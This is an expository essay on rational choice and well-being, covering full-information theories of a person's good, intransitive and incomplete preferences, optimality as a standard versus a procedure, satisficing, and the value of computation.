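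If these conditions hold, she can find the best of N lives in N − 1 comparisons by keeping the one she prefers each time. Nobody could make 10⁸⁸⁰⁰ comparisons, but the best life would still exist. If one of the conditions fails, there may be no best life.

Sensible comparisons can fail to be transitive. If the student judges lives by their work, family and surroundings, and prefers whichever of two lives is better in at least two of these respects, the student could prefer life A to life B, B to C, and C to A.

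| Life | Work | Family | Surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | best | worst | middle |
| Violinist | middle | best | worst |
| Farmer | worst | middle | best |

Suppose a woman compares three possible lives by watching a film of each. She prefers the doctor's life to the violinist's, the violinist's to the farmer's, and the farmer's to the doctor's. If she watches the films one after another and, after each new one, keeps whichever of the two lives she prefers, she will choose the life she sees last.

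Even a perfect ranking of lives wouldn't be enough for an agent that chooses a policy, because a policy usually leaves several lives possible. The student also has to compare gambles, and the films alone don't give her those comparisons. Suppose her preferences are transitive after all, and she ranks the doctor's life first, the violinist's second and the farmer's third. She must decide how likely the doctor's life has to be for her to give up a guaranteed life as a violinist for a gamble between the doctor's life and the farmer's. If her answer is 70 percent, the violinist's life has a utility of 0.7 on a scale where the farmer's has 0 and the doctor's has 1.

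### Ideal judges

Philosophers used imaginary judges of this kind long before Russell, usually to define what is good for a person. A person's actual desires are a poor guide to what is good for her. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible. Philosophers who still want to base a person's good on her desires therefore turn to the desires she would have if she knew more. These theories, called full-information accounts, differ in what they idealise.

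In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), Henry Sidgwick considers defining a person's good as what he would now desire if he accurately foresaw and fully imagined the consequences of every course of action open to him.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls applies the idea to plans of life. A few principles of rational choice rule out the worse plans. For example, one plan is better than another if it achieves all the same aims and some others too. Of the remaining plans, the rational one is the one the person would choose with "deliberative rationality", after using all the relevant facts to consider carefully what carrying out each plan would be like. Rawls idealises both what the person knows and how carefully they reflect.

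In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt calls a desire rational if a person would have it after "cognitive psychotherapy". Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, explains that the person repeatedly and vividly pictures every piece of information that would affect his desires in a particular way. The information comes only from logic, publicly accessible evidence and the science of his day, so he need not be omniscient. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, objects that what is good for a person would then depend implausibly on the state of science.

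Peter Railton went furthest in 1986, imagining a version of the person with perfect powers of reasoning and full knowledge of the world, its laws, her own history and all her possibilities. On his account, a person's good depends on what this adviser would want her actual self to want, which may differ from what the adviser wants for herself. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, shows why Railton needs the distinction. If an uneducated labourer's fully informed self has come to love proving theorems, that self's wish to tackle a hard one has little to do with what would make the labourer's life good.

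Russell's viewer is less idealized than Railton's adviser, since she sees only two lives and judges them as the person she is now. But for her verdicts to identify the best of all lives, someone would have to watch the films of every life, and that judge would be much more like Railton's adviser.

### One judge for every life

No human could know everything, so a person would need a different psychology to do so. Velleman points out that there may be many ways to alter her psychology to make this possible, and that the altered versions of her might want different things. What she would want if she knew everything may therefore have no single answer.

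Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the approach is unworkable. If the judge only reads about the lives, she may miss what they are like to live. If she lives them one after another and remembers them all, she no longer experiences each as its owner would. Campbell (2006), in *Phenomenal Well-Being*, illustrates this with a judge whose lives all include 1963. President Kennedy's assassination would shock her only the first time. Loeb adds that repetition might leave her bored or bitter.

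The best reply is to let the judge forget. Sobel considers this and rejects it, but Campbell develops it in detail. The judge loses all memory of her other lives when she enters a new one, and afterwards remembers everything. She compares the lives two at a time and can repeat each as often as she likes. Every time is like the first, so the order in which she lives them doesn't change how they feel.

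Forgetting keeps the judge's experience of one life from affecting her experience of another, but her verdict still depends on the point of view from which she compares them after she wakes. Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, considers someone choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. Only a certain sort of person can fully appreciate either life. A judge who could appreciate both would be so changeable that she would have no character of her own from which to prefer one.

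Norlin (1995), reviewing the article, replies that this makes such a judge hard to imagine but doesn't prove her impossible. Campbell concedes that nobody can fully appreciate two incompatible lives at once. He says nobody can taste chocolate and strawberry ice cream at once either, yet people compare them easily.

But eating strawberry ice cream doesn't change what a person wants from ice cream, whereas living a life can change what she wants from life. Campbell can use the comparison because he asks his judge only which life felt more satisfying from the inside, and he expects all judges to agree on the answer. He accepts that the most satisfying life open to someone might be a serial killer's, and that most people, even when fully informed, would not want that life for themselves. So his judge ranks lives by how they feel, but Russell needs them ranked by preferences, which may concern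 other people or the truth as much as the person's own feelings.

In *Against utilitarianism*, the writer Gwern argues that Sobel's case depends on requiring the judge never to make a mistake. Without that requirement, the judge could have incomplete information and sometimes contradict herself. This is a good defence if the judge's role is to discover preferences that exist independently of her verdict. It is weaker if her verdict is supposed to make something a preference, because she would then have nothing to be mistaken about.

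The philosopher David Enoch made a related point in 2005. It makes sense to keep a watch's battery charged because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, the watch would be right even with a dying battery. Likewise, if a person's attitudes determine what is good for her, it isn't obvious why they should be improved before they count. Sobel's example of someone who has never tasted pineapple but would love it suggests an answer. Until she tastes it, she has an attitude only to her own idea of pineapple. Tasting it gives her an attitude to the taste itself for the first time, rather than correcting one she already had. Russell's films would likewise give people attitudes to lives that they didn't have before.

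### Whether the judge is still the same person

The fully informed judge may also care about things that the person doesn't. Norlin illustrates Rosati's argument with somebody who freely points out her friends' faults. To understand how this hurts them, the judge has to feel with them. If the person lacks empathy, the judge's wishes may not move her, just as someone who hates chocolate doesn't have to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary version of her loves it. Loeb thinks the judge would be so different from the actual person that even what the judge wants for that person seems irrelevant.

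Railton's adviser is supposed to allow for the difference between herself and her actual self, but Shemmer replies that the theory doesn't specify how. The adviser might want leisure for herself and hard work for her actual self. Requiring her to be benevolent doesn't help, because benevolence means wanting to promote the person's well-being, and well-being is what the theory was meant to define.

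Rosati's argument relies on internalism, roughly the view that something can be good for a person only if she is capable of caring about it. Sarch (2010) concludes that none of her five arguments for internalism succeeds. Beaulieu gives a different answer in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, counting a person's ideals about whom to become as part of her present motivation. Rosati allows that the adviser's verdict can carry authority if it addresses the concerns that made the person seek a wider view. Sarch's reply is of little help to Russell, because a person doesn't prefer something she could never care about, even if it can be good for her.

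Russell avoids much of this trouble by making the present person the judge, but it returns with lives that would change her. Shemmer gives the example of a fully informed self who undergoes a religious conversion that the evidence permits but doesn't require. If the viewer experiences such a life from the inside, she may end up converted and prefer it, but if she watches it with her present convictions intact, she may find it appalling. Appealing to "who she is now" doesn't settle which viewing counts.

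A more cautious approach drops the requirement of full information. In *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, Fumagalli (2025) rejects the ideal versions but defends a theory based on the preferences people can form from accurate information and considered judgement. He allows the amount of information required to vary with the person and the choice. Norlin similarly suggests that "full information" could mean everything a person is capable of knowing. This keeps the judge recognisable, but a person can become well informed about only a handful of lives, so these preferences won't rank the rest.

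Sobel has a deeper reason to doubt that more information would complete the ranking. According to Murphy's *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (1999), Sobel argues that people can value things as they do partly because of the limitations these theories remove.

### Preferences made at the moment of choice

Many psychologists and economists think people often have no preference until they have to choose. In a 1971 experiment, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of gambles, one with a good chance of a small prize and one with a small chance of a larger prize. Many chose the safer gamble but put a higher price on the riskier one. The two answers can't have come from a single stored ranking. Robert Sugden and other critics, whom Fumagalli discusses, see no general reason to believe that a consistent "inner rational agent" underlies such choices.

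Russell's account requires only that the viewer would give the same answer however somebody showed her the films, not that she has a stored ranking. For some pairs of films she surely would. Russell points out that people would like to avoid extinction, or a future as batteries for machines, but he admits that their preferences become much murkier in the details. If she understands both films and swapping their order still reverses her answer, it is hard to see what could make one answer rather than the other her real preference.

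Fumagalli defends a rule for such cases proposed by the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel. Under this rule, one option is clearly better than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. If her choice varies with irrelevant features of the situation, the rule does not rank the two, unless she has demonstrably misread her options.

This rule can't produce a cycle. If each of three lives were clearly better than the next in a circle, someone offered all three couldn't choose any of them, because each would be ruled out by another. The student's preferences among the lives of a doctor, a violinist and a farmer therefore don't form a cycle under this rule. If she picks the doctor's life when all three are available, the farmer's life isn't clearly better than it, even though she prefers farming when choosing between only those two.

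Fumagalli grants that the rule may decide little when people are very inconsistent, but he thinks this is rare. He cites experiments in which people were willing to revise their choices once they noticed that they were intransitive. Nobody has run such an experiment on whole lives, which are much harder to compare than the options in a laboratory.

### Many lives that nothing beats

If some comparisons have no answer, there may be no single best life. Some lives can still be undominated, meaning that the person prefers no other life open to her over them. Suppose the student cares about music and family but has no rate at which she would trade one for the other. She prefers one life to another only if it is better in one respect and at least as good in the other.

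| Life | Music | Family |
|---|---|---|
| Touring soloist | 9 | 3 |
| Orchestra player | 6 | 6 |
| Village music teacher | 3 | 9 |
| Studio musician | 8 | 2 |

The soloist's life beats the studio musician's in both respects. The other three lives are undominated, but they aren't tied. If the soloist's life and the teacher's were equally good, a slightly better violin would make the soloist's preferable. The student still has no preference between the two lives after that improvement, so they aren't equally good.

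Campbell tries to rank lives even when the judge can't decide which of some pairs is more satisfying. A life gets two points for each comparison it wins and one for each the judge can't decide. Suppose the judge can't decide between X and Y, or between Y and Z, but clearly finds X more satisfying than Z. X then scores 3, Y scores 2 and Z scores 1, so they rank in that order.

This works if every life has a place on one scale and the judge merely misses small differences. It fails for the student, because the scores would depend on which other lives were on the list. Adding ten slightly worse versions of the soloist's life would give the soloist 20 more points and the teacher only 10. Adding ten slightly worse versions of the teacher's life would do the reverse.

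A reader's comment on *Against utilitarianism* proposes that one life is better than another only if the well-informed versions of a person agree that it is. On this view, if they disagree, the two lives are incomparable. The proposal therefore accepts gaps in the ranking, whereas Velleman and Sobel treat the disagreement as a defect.

Incomplete preferences can make a choice much easier. If the student made 300 choices, each adding one unit to either music or family, every possible combination would be undominated, so she could decide by tossing a coin.

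A weaker form of expected utility theory also holds without the completeness axiom. In 1962 Robert Aumann showed that, under suitable conditions, some utility function still gives a higher number to whichever option the agent prefers. A higher number no longer implies a preference, but an agent that maximises such a function always chooses an undominated option, meaning one to which it prefers no available alternative.

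An agent that makes its choices one at a time has no such guarantee. The student could give up the soloist's life for the teacher's, since she doesn't prefer either, and later the teacher's for the studio musician's for the same reason. She would then have less music and less family than she started with. She can avoid this by comparing each new option with those she has already turned down, or by choosing a whole policy at the start.

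Incomplete preferences don't always bring an undominated life within reach, either. The woman who lost the key to her life savings may have no preference between many ways of living. But for almost any life without the money, she would prefer another in which she types in the right key and then lives much as before. So nearly all her undominated lives probably begin with her typing in a key that she can't compute.

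## Whether an unreachable optimum can be the standard of rationality

A perfectly rational agent always takes the best action open to it. For the woman who lost the key to her life savings, that action is probably to type in the right key, so by this standard she isn't perfectly rational if she types anything else. Many people would find this unfair. They would argue that rationality can't require what no agent can do, and since no agent can find the best life, rationality doesn't require anyone to find it.

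This argument borrows from moral philosophy the principle that people are obliged to do something only if they can do it ("ought implies can"). But the conclusion is about finding the best life, and a perfectly rational agent only has to take the best actions, whether or not it has worked out that they are best. The woman, for example, could type the right 64 characters in under a minute. Whether rationality can require this of her depends on the sense in which she can do it.

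### Doing what one cannot identify

Moral philosophers have the same dispute about objective consequentialism, the view that people ought to do whatever will in fact have the best consequences. Howard-Snyder (1997), in *The Rejection of Objective Consequentialism*, argues that this view conflicts with "ought implies can". A chess novice can make any series of legal moves, including at least one that would beat the former world champion Anatoly Karpov, but she can't beat him. Similarly, Howard-Snyder argues, people can't produce the best consequences, even though they can make the movements that would produce them.

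Andrić (2016), in *Is Objective Consequentialism Compatible with the Principle that “Ought” Implies “Can”?*, traces the disagreement to two accounts of ability. Howard-Snyder thinks that a person can do something only if trying to do it would make success very likely. Erik Carlson replies with the example of a safe that opens to the number 448-961-5237. Anyone can dial that number, and whoever dials it opens the safe, so in a sense anyone can open it. Andrić thinks ordinary judgment favours Howard-Snyder. He adds Eric Wiland's example that you can't write an article explaining how to cure AIDS, even though you could press the keys that would produce one.

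Carlson also replies that objective consequentialism only requires the novice to make certain moves, each of which she can make. Andrić rejects this reply too, but he agrees that Howard-Snyder's argument fails, because he rejects her premise that objective consequentialism requires people to produce the best consequences in every possible situation. Qizilbash (1999), in *The Rejection of Objective Consequentialism: A Comment*, holds that "ought implies can" counts against the theory even if it applies only to actions people can perform.

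Howard-Snyder's sense of "can" seems more relevant to rationality than Carlson's. Suppose the woman types 64 characters at random and happens to enter the right key. She has done what Savage's ideal person would have done with her evidence, but only by luck, and her choice was no more rational than if she had entered a wrong key. We can therefore use expected utility to judge which action was best, but not how well she reasoned.

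### A criterion and a procedure

Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, draws a similar distinction to defend the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being. Critics had objected that nobody could apply this theory in practice. Bales replies that they confuse a criterion for what makes a choice right with a procedure for arriving at a choice. A criterion can be correct even if people would do badly by trying to apply it.

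R. M. Hare developed this idea in *Moral Thinking* (1981). He imagined an archangel with superhuman knowledge and powers of thought, who could apply the criterion directly to every situation. Human beings usually do better by following simple principles, which they can choose carefully when they have time to think. In 1984, Peter Railton gave the example of Juan, who makes an extra trip to see his wife because she seems depressed, although sending the fare to a charity might have done more good. A man who would skip the trip for that reason might do less good over his life, so Juan may have the best character for producing good results even if this act was not the best one.

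The distinction between criterion and procedure also applies to rationality. Russell's cyclist chose the slower crash without calculating anything. But if agents don't decide by applying the criterion, they need another procedure, and philosophers have often suggested expected utility. They reason that nobody can know which act will turn out best, but people can at least work out which is best on their evidence.

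Feldman (2006), in *Actual Utility, the Objection from Impracticality, and the Move to Expected Utility*, argues that moving to expected utility makes the task harder. He starts from Frank Jackson's example of a doctor, Jill, who has three treatments for her patient John. Treatment B will certainly cure him but with side effects (worth 75). Of treatments A and C, one would cure him completely (worth 100) and the other would kill him (worth −100), but Jill doesn't know which is which. A and C each have an expected utility of 0, so she should prescribe B.

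The calculation is easy only because Jackson has already narrowed the options and supplied their possible outcomes, values and probabilities. Feldman found that American doctors can prescribe at least 24,000 drugs, which makes nearly 288 million pairs. For each option, Jill would have to list every way the world might turn out, including remote possibilities such as John fathering a child who grows up to be as bad as Hitler, and assign each a value and a probability. To find the act with the best actual results, she would need to know only one outcome for each option. Feldman concludes that no real doctor could finish the calculation before her patient died.

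Defenders of expected utility usually reply that rough estimates will do. Feldman answers that people could just as well make rough estimates of actual utility. He also denies that blame depends on whether someone maximises expected utility. A drunken doctor who gives up on his calculations and hands over the first bottle in the drawer is to blame even if that drug happens to have the highest expected utility. A careful doctor is not to blame if a burst of solar radiation makes his calculator go wrong. Feldman thinks someone who doesn't know what to do may sometimes do best to ask an expert, follow convention or toss a coin, and should only occasionally calculate.

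Feldman's argument is convincing as an objection to one procedure, but he overstates how much of the calculation Jill needs. If two drugs would both cure John and she has no evidence that either is more likely to lead to a dangerous descendant, that possibility affects both expected utilities equally, so she can ignore it when comparing them. She couldn't ignore it if she were comparing the drugs' actual results. Feldman's argument also doesn't count against using expected utility purely as a criterion. He thinks Bales had already answered the complaint that a criterion is impractical.

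### What a criterion is for if nobody can apply it

People can be wrong by a standard that nobody can fully apply, and not know it. For more than a century, chess experts believed that a king and two bishops couldn't generally beat a king and a knight. In the 1980s, the computer scientist Ken Thompson used a computer to work through every such position and found that the bishops can nearly always win. The experts had been wrong even when nobody could check. They could not have been wrong if "the best move" had meant only "the move that experts recommend".

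People can also use a criterion to judge procedures. Camara could prove that his investor's greedy rule earns at least half of the best possible result because that result is well defined, even when no one can compute it. People can sometimes also use a criterion to compare two options without finding the best one. The student knows that a life with a slightly better violin is better than an otherwise identical life, although she can't list all her possible lives.

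None of this makes a person irrational for missing the optimum. But it does assume that there is an optimum to miss.

### Plans that can always be extended

In *Against Optimality*, Pollock denies that real plans have an optimum. He begins by arguing that agents have to choose plans rather than single actions. Suppose a one-ton truck has to move a ton of gold and a ton of silver, and delivering each is worth 10. A trip costs 1, and carrying both loads at once does an expected 5 in damage to the springs. Carrying both is worth 20 − 1 − 5 = 14, while carrying either alone is worth 9. The best single action is therefore to carry both, but a plan to carry them in two separate trips is worth 18.

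A natural next proposal is that an agent should adopt a plan only if no competing plan has a higher expected value. Two plans compete if carrying out both would be worth less than one of them alone. Pollock's example is an office robot that has to copy a document and deliver it to one of two offices. Suppose the first delivery is worth 12 and a second is worth nothing. Going to office 1 lowers the total value by 2 and going to office 2 lowers it by 3, so the deliveries on their own are worth 10 and 9. Making both would be worth only 7, so the plans compete, and office 1 seems the obvious choice.

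But the robot could also do other things. If recharging its battery is worth 5 and emptying the bins is worth 4, it has these plans, among others:

| Plan | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Deliver to office 1 | 10 |
| Deliver to office 2, then recharge | 14 |
| Deliver to office 1, then recharge | 15 |
| Deliver to office 2, recharge, then empty the bins | 18 |
| Deliver to office 1, recharge, then empty the bins | 19 |

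Each plan competes with the one above it and is better. As long as the robot can add another useful errand, the series continues, so no plan is better than all its competitors. By this rule, it would never be rational to adopt any plan, which Pollock considers absurd.

One might object that delivering a document and recharging a battery are unrelated plans, so the robot shouldn't compare the combination with a single delivery. Pollock answers that moving the gold and moving the silver are also unrelated, yet the best plan for the truck combines them.

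### Complete plans

Errands can't be added to a plan that already covers the rest of the agent's existence. Pollock calls such a plan a universal plan, and decision theorists call essentially the same thing a policy. He rejects the idea that an agent should compare universal plans by their expected values and adopt the best, because no realistic agent could construct one, though he grants that the idea seems plausible at first. An agent that noticed only 300 yes-or-no features of its situation would have to plan for 2³⁰⁰, or about 2×10⁹⁰, different situations. A general instruction could cover some of them together, but Pollock thinks it preposterous to suppose that this would reduce the work enough.

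This objection differs from the one about the robot. The table continues without end only because each plan leaves the rest of the robot's time blank, so another plan can always improve on it by filling in a little more. A policy for a whole life covers every step, and if there are finitely many steps, with finitely many possible actions and observations at each, then there are finitely many policies and at least one has the highest expected utility.

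Comparing whole policies also settles the robot's choice if its other errands don't depend on which office it visits. For every policy that includes delivering to office 2, there is an otherwise identical policy that includes delivering to office 1 instead and is worth 1 more. The best policy must therefore include delivering to office 1. The robot can work this out without knowing what else the best policy includes.

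Pollock's argument that the optimum is undefined therefore fails when agents compare policies for a whole finite life. An immortal agent might still have no best policy. In 1983 Pollock described a wine that gets better every day, so that someone who lives for ever always does better by waiting another day to drink it, but gets nothing if she waits for ever. A mortal drinker doesn't have this problem, though incomplete preferences could leave her with several undominated policies instead of a best one. Pollock's argument doesn't rely on incomplete preferences.

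Pollock has another reason for denying that there is an optimum, which is that reasoning about the real world may never finish, so an agent might keep finding better plans without limit. If there are only finitely many policies, the improvements must eventually stop, though the agent may never know that they have. Pollock's objection that real agents can't find the best policy still stands, but it is compatible with treating that policy as a criterion of rationality.

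### Improving a plan without perfecting it

Pollock's alternative, locally global planning, is more useful as a procedure. The agent keeps a master plan, which combines all the plans it has adopted but not yet carried out. When it thinks of a change C to its master plan M, it calculates

MEV(C, M) = EV(M changed by C) − EV(M),

where EV is expected value and MEV is the marginal expected value of the change. It is rational to make the change if and only if this is positive. The agent starts with an empty plan and can go on improving it for the rest of its life.

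Changing a master plan may mean removing part of it. If a robot truck plans to buy petrol at one station and then discovers a cheaper one, adding the second stop without cancelling the first would send it to both. But the agent can leave most of its master plan alone. Otherwise, Pollock points out, he would have to replan his entire life to make a sandwich for lunch. A master plan also stays fairly small. Thirty plans of ten steps each add up to 300 instructions, while a universal plan that covered every combination of the conditions in those instructions would need 2³⁰⁰.

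Pollock distinguishes his proposal from satisficing, in which an agent accepts an option that is good enough and stops looking. His agent acts on the best plan it has found so far but replaces it whenever it finds a better one.

The method relies on the values of different plans normally adding up, and on the agent noticing when they don't, so it can get stuck. The student in her city flat, for example, could improve her life only by changing her home, transport, pet and work all at once. Pollock's rule allows this change, but she first has to think of it. He suggests starting with a single new plan and then repairing any conflicts with the master plan. If she considers moving to the country cottage and changing nothing else, her total falls from 17 to 16, so she may never look further.

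The philosopher Paul Weirich prefers to keep optimisation but shorten the list of options. He argues that choosing the best of the salient options, those that stand out to the agent, has the merits of locally global planning without some of its drawbacks. He still thinks decision theory should learn from Pollock about settling for improvements when an agent can't realistically optimise among all its options.

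One drawback of Pollock's rule is that it allows an agent to take a small improvement when it can see a larger one. Suppose the robot notices that it could gain 1 by taking a shorter route or 6 by combining two errands, but can't do both. Each change has a positive marginal expected value, so the rule counts either as rational. A rule of choosing the best salient option would require the robot to combine the errands. Pollock would probably agree, because he says an agent choosing between two master plans should choose the one with the higher expected value. If so, the two views differ little in this case.

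Both views leave open how hard an agent should look for options. If aspirin is the only drug that occurs to Dr Jill, she chooses the best salient option by prescribing it, even if she would have thought of a cure after another minute.

### When a step towards the ideal makes things worse

When nobody can reach the ideal, using it as a guide by trying to come closer to it can be a mistake. In 1956 the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that if one of the conditions for an optimum can't be met, meeting the others is generally no longer the best policy. This result is known as the theory of second best.

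Suppose a woman is deciding whether to open a bakery. Success would be worth 100 to her and failure −20, and the chance of success is 30 percent. Opening it therefore has an expected value of 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 20 = 16, compared with 0 for doing nothing. But she mistakenly thinks that the chance of success is 60 percent and that failure would be three times as bad as it would really be.

| Errors she makes | Value she calculates | What she does | What it is really worth |
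|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 60 = 36 | opens the bakery | 16 |
| Only the fear of failure | 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 60 = −12 | does nothing | 0 |
| Only the optimism | 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 20 = 52 | opens the bakery | 16 |
| Neither | 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 20 = 16 | opens the bakery | 16 |

If someone makes forecasts that are too optimistic but is also too cautious about risk, correcting only her optimism can make her choice worse even though her beliefs become more accurate. Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo argued in 1993 that people in organisations tend to make both errors. Camara's investor faces a similar problem, because obeying the expected utility axioms is part of the ideal but can leave her with almost nothing.

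### Degrees of rationality

In *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019), the philosopher Julia Staffel asks when it helps to come closer to an ideal that one can't reach. Ideally, a person's degrees of confidence in various claims would be coherent, meaning that they obey the laws of probability. Staffel measures how far they are from coherence and argues that reducing this distance in the right way brings some of the benefits of full coherence.

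Suppose someone is 60 percent confident that it will rain tomorrow and also 60 percent confident that it won't. She would pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains, and another 60 cents for one that pays a dollar if it doesn't. She would spend $1.20 and get back $1 whether or not it rains. If she lowers both confidences to 55 percent, her certain loss falls from 20 cents to 10.

Her beliefs also become more accurate. A common measure of inaccuracy squares the gap between each degree of confidence and the truth, which counts as 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, then adds the squares. At 60 percent, the total is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, whether or not it rains. At 55 percent it is 0.505, and at 50 percent, where she is fully coherent, it is 0.5.

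However, reducing her incoherence does not guarantee that she becomes more accurate. If she became 90 percent confident of rain and 15 percent confident of no rain, her certain loss would fall to 5 cents. But if it then stayed dry, her inaccuracy would be 0.9² + 0.85², or about 1.53, nearly three times as high as before. She can be sure of becoming more accurate if she moves straight towards the nearest coherent degrees of confidence.

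Boris Babic raised another difficulty in 2021. If people with incoherent beliefs learn from evidence by the usual rule, Bayes' theorem, they can become more incoherent, depending on what they happen to observe. Luck may then determine which of two people counts as more rational.

Staffel's results also don't carry over directly from beliefs to lives. If the woman with the lost savings types 63 of the 64 characters correctly, she still gets no money.

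### Standards made for limited agents

David Thorstad, in *Inquiry under Bounds* (2024), defends standards that take an agent's limits into account from the start. Following the economist Herbert Simon, he focuses on how people inquire, not only on what they end up believing or choosing. He judges inquiry by its consequences, including the time and effort it takes. Suppose the student compares five jobs and stops because she reasonably expects that looking at more would take more time and effort than it is worth. Even if she misses a better sixth job, her decision to stop was rational, and not just an excusable failure to compare them all.

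Jennifer Carr objected in 2022 that such theories depend too much on context, because somebody has to decide which limits count. If the student compares the jobs late at night and makes a mistake, she may have done as well as anyone so tired could, but she has still done badly for someone of her ability, and she could have slept first. Whether she was rational seems to depend on which of these facts we hold fixed.

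Thorstad thinks his approach can answer this objection. The objection is also less damaging than it looks, because perfect rationality allows for some limitations too. Alice can be perfectly rational without knowing whether the mine has a future, and so can the student without being able to work in two cities at once, but both must still work out which option is best.

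## Standards of rationality for agents with limited computation

Since the 1950s, economists, statisticians and computer scientists have proposed standards that allow for the time and effort it takes to work out which option is best. Some apply to the option an agent accepts, some to how long it thinks, and others to the program that does its thinking.

### Satisficing

Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), describes a limited agent that looks for a satisfactory option instead of the best one. The agent sets an aspiration level, the lowest value it will accept, then examines options one at a time and takes the first whose possible outcomes all reach that level. Simon named this satisficing in 1956.

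Someone selling a house might decide that $15,000 is acceptable and take the first offer of at least that much. Simon defends this rule against the objection that a rational seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000. He replies that she may never have both offers in front of her. If offers arrive one after another, she has to accept or refuse each before she sees the next.

Satisficing can save a lot of work. Simon tried a similar method on two chess positions, looking for a move that led to a clearly won position rather than the best move. Eight moves by each player allow about 10²⁴ continuations, but he had to examine fewer than 100.

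Satisficing also works for someone who has no rate at which she would trade one good thing for another, because she can set a separate level for each. If the student wants at least 5 for music and 5 for family, she will reject the touring soloist's life (9 and 3) and the village teacher's (3 and 9) and accept the orchestra player's (6 and 6). But satisficing doesn't guarantee her an undominated life. If her levels were 8 for music and 2 for family, and she looked at the studio musician's life (8 and 2) first, she would accept it, although the soloist's is better in both respects.

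Simon's 1956 paper shows why such a modest method may be enough. He imagines an animal that wanders along branching paths in search of food and can see only a few steps ahead. Suppose one branching point in 10,000 has food, ten paths lead on from each point, and the animal can see three steps ahead. Each step then reveals about 1,000 new points, with a 9.5 percent chance that at least one has food. If the animal can take 100 steps between meals, its chance of starving before the next one is only about 0.006 percent. If it can take only 20 steps, the chance is about 18 percent, so the same method is much more dangerous.

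In his 1978 Nobel lecture, Simon said that people can satisfice either by finding the best solution for a simplified world or by finding a satisfactory solution for a more realistic one. The student's twelve-year table is a simplified world because it reduces her life to two places and one number a year.

### Where "good enough" comes from

Satisficing needs a rule for setting the aspiration level. Simon suggests that the level rises when the agent finds satisfactory options easily and falls when it doesn't. A persistent agent may look for more options before it lowers the level. Florian Artinger and Gerd Gigerenzer (2024) found that 97 percent of 628 used-car dealers used a form of satisficing to price their cars. Most started in the middle of the price range for similar cars and cut the price by about 3 percent if a car hadn't sold after 24 days.

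How well the method works depends on the level. Suppose the house seller gets one offer a day for three days, each equally likely to be anything between $10,000 and $20,000, and must take the third if she refuses the first two.

| What she holds out for on the first two days | Expected price |
|---|---|
| Nothing: she takes the first offer | $15,000 |
| $19,000 on both days | $15,855 |
| $15,000 on both days | $16,875 |
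| $16,250 on the first day, $15,000 on the second | $16,953 |

The last row shows the best she can do. Simon shows in an appendix that the seller should accept any offer above the price she could expect by waiting. If she refuses the second offer, she gets the third, which averages $15,000, so she should accept the second only if it is above $15,000. Refusing the first offer therefore gives her an expected price of 0.5 × $17,500 + 0.5 × $15,000 = $16,250, so she should accept the first only if it is above $16,250. To calculate these thresholds, she has to know how likely every offer is. Simon expects a seller without this knowledge to start with a high price and adjust it as offers come in.

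A fixed level of $15,000 costs her $78 on average, but a fixed level of $19,000 costs her nearly $1,100. This comparison relies on expected value, the standard that satisficing was supposed to replace. Simon accepts that judging whether one procedure is more rational than another usually requires a broader standard that covers both. But he argues that agents generally can't apply that standard themselves, because they don't know what a longer search would cost them or how to weigh a salary against a climate.

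Another problem with letting experience set the aspiration level is that someone who has had few good options may learn to expect little and accept the first poor job she finds. By Simon's rule she has done nothing wrong, even if she would have found a much better job with one more afternoon of searching.

### The value of a computation

The British statistician I. J. Good called the usual standard of rationality Type I and proposed another, Type II. Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) quotes his definition of Type II as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs." An agent that aims at this has to decide which computations to carry out and when to stop, which is called metareasoning.

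In the late 1980s, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald worked out how to put a value on a single computation:

value of a computation = E(value of the best option afterwards) − value of the best option now − cost.

Suppose option A is worth 10 and option B appears to be worth 8. An hour's thought would show that B is really worth either 14 or 2, with equal probability. The agent would then take B if it is worth 14, and otherwise take A and get 10. It can therefore expect 0.5 × 14 + 0.5 × 10 = 12 after thinking, compared with 10 if it takes A at once. The hour's thought is worth 12 − 10 = 2, minus whatever the agent gives up by spending the hour thinking. If thinking could show only that B was worth 9 or 7, it would be worth nothing, because the agent would take A either way.

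Working out the value of every possible series of computations is much harder, so Russell and Wefald used an approximation in which the agent assumes that it can carry out at most one more computation before it acts. This can make it stop too early. Suppose B again seems to be worth 8, and the answers to two separate questions will each raise or lower that figure by 2. One answer can raise B to 10 at most, which equals A, so asking a single question seems useless. But if both answers are favourable, B is worth 12. If each question reduces the agent's payoff by 0.1, the agent should ask the first, and ask the second only if the first answer is favourable. It then gains 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 on average from choosing better, and loses 0.15 on average from asking the questions.

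*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) proves that the one-step rule never keeps an agent thinking when the best policy would have it stop.

They also prove a limit on how much thinking is worthwhile. The average number of computations under the best policy is at most the value of knowing everything divided by the cost of one computation. If full knowledge of B is worth 2 and each step of thought costs 0.5, the agent should expect to think for at most four steps.

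This limit applies only to the average. Suppose a doctor can choose between a treatment that works half the time and another that works either one third or two thirds of the time, with equal odds. Her computer can simulate the second treatment as often as she likes, at a small cost each time. Each simulated success doubles the odds that the second treatment is better, and each failure halves them. At a suitable cost, she should continue until successes and failures differ by two. Each pair of simulations has a 4/9 chance of giving one success and one failure, which leaves her where she started. She therefore has about one chance in 3,300 of still being undecided after twenty simulations, and no fixed number is sure to be enough.

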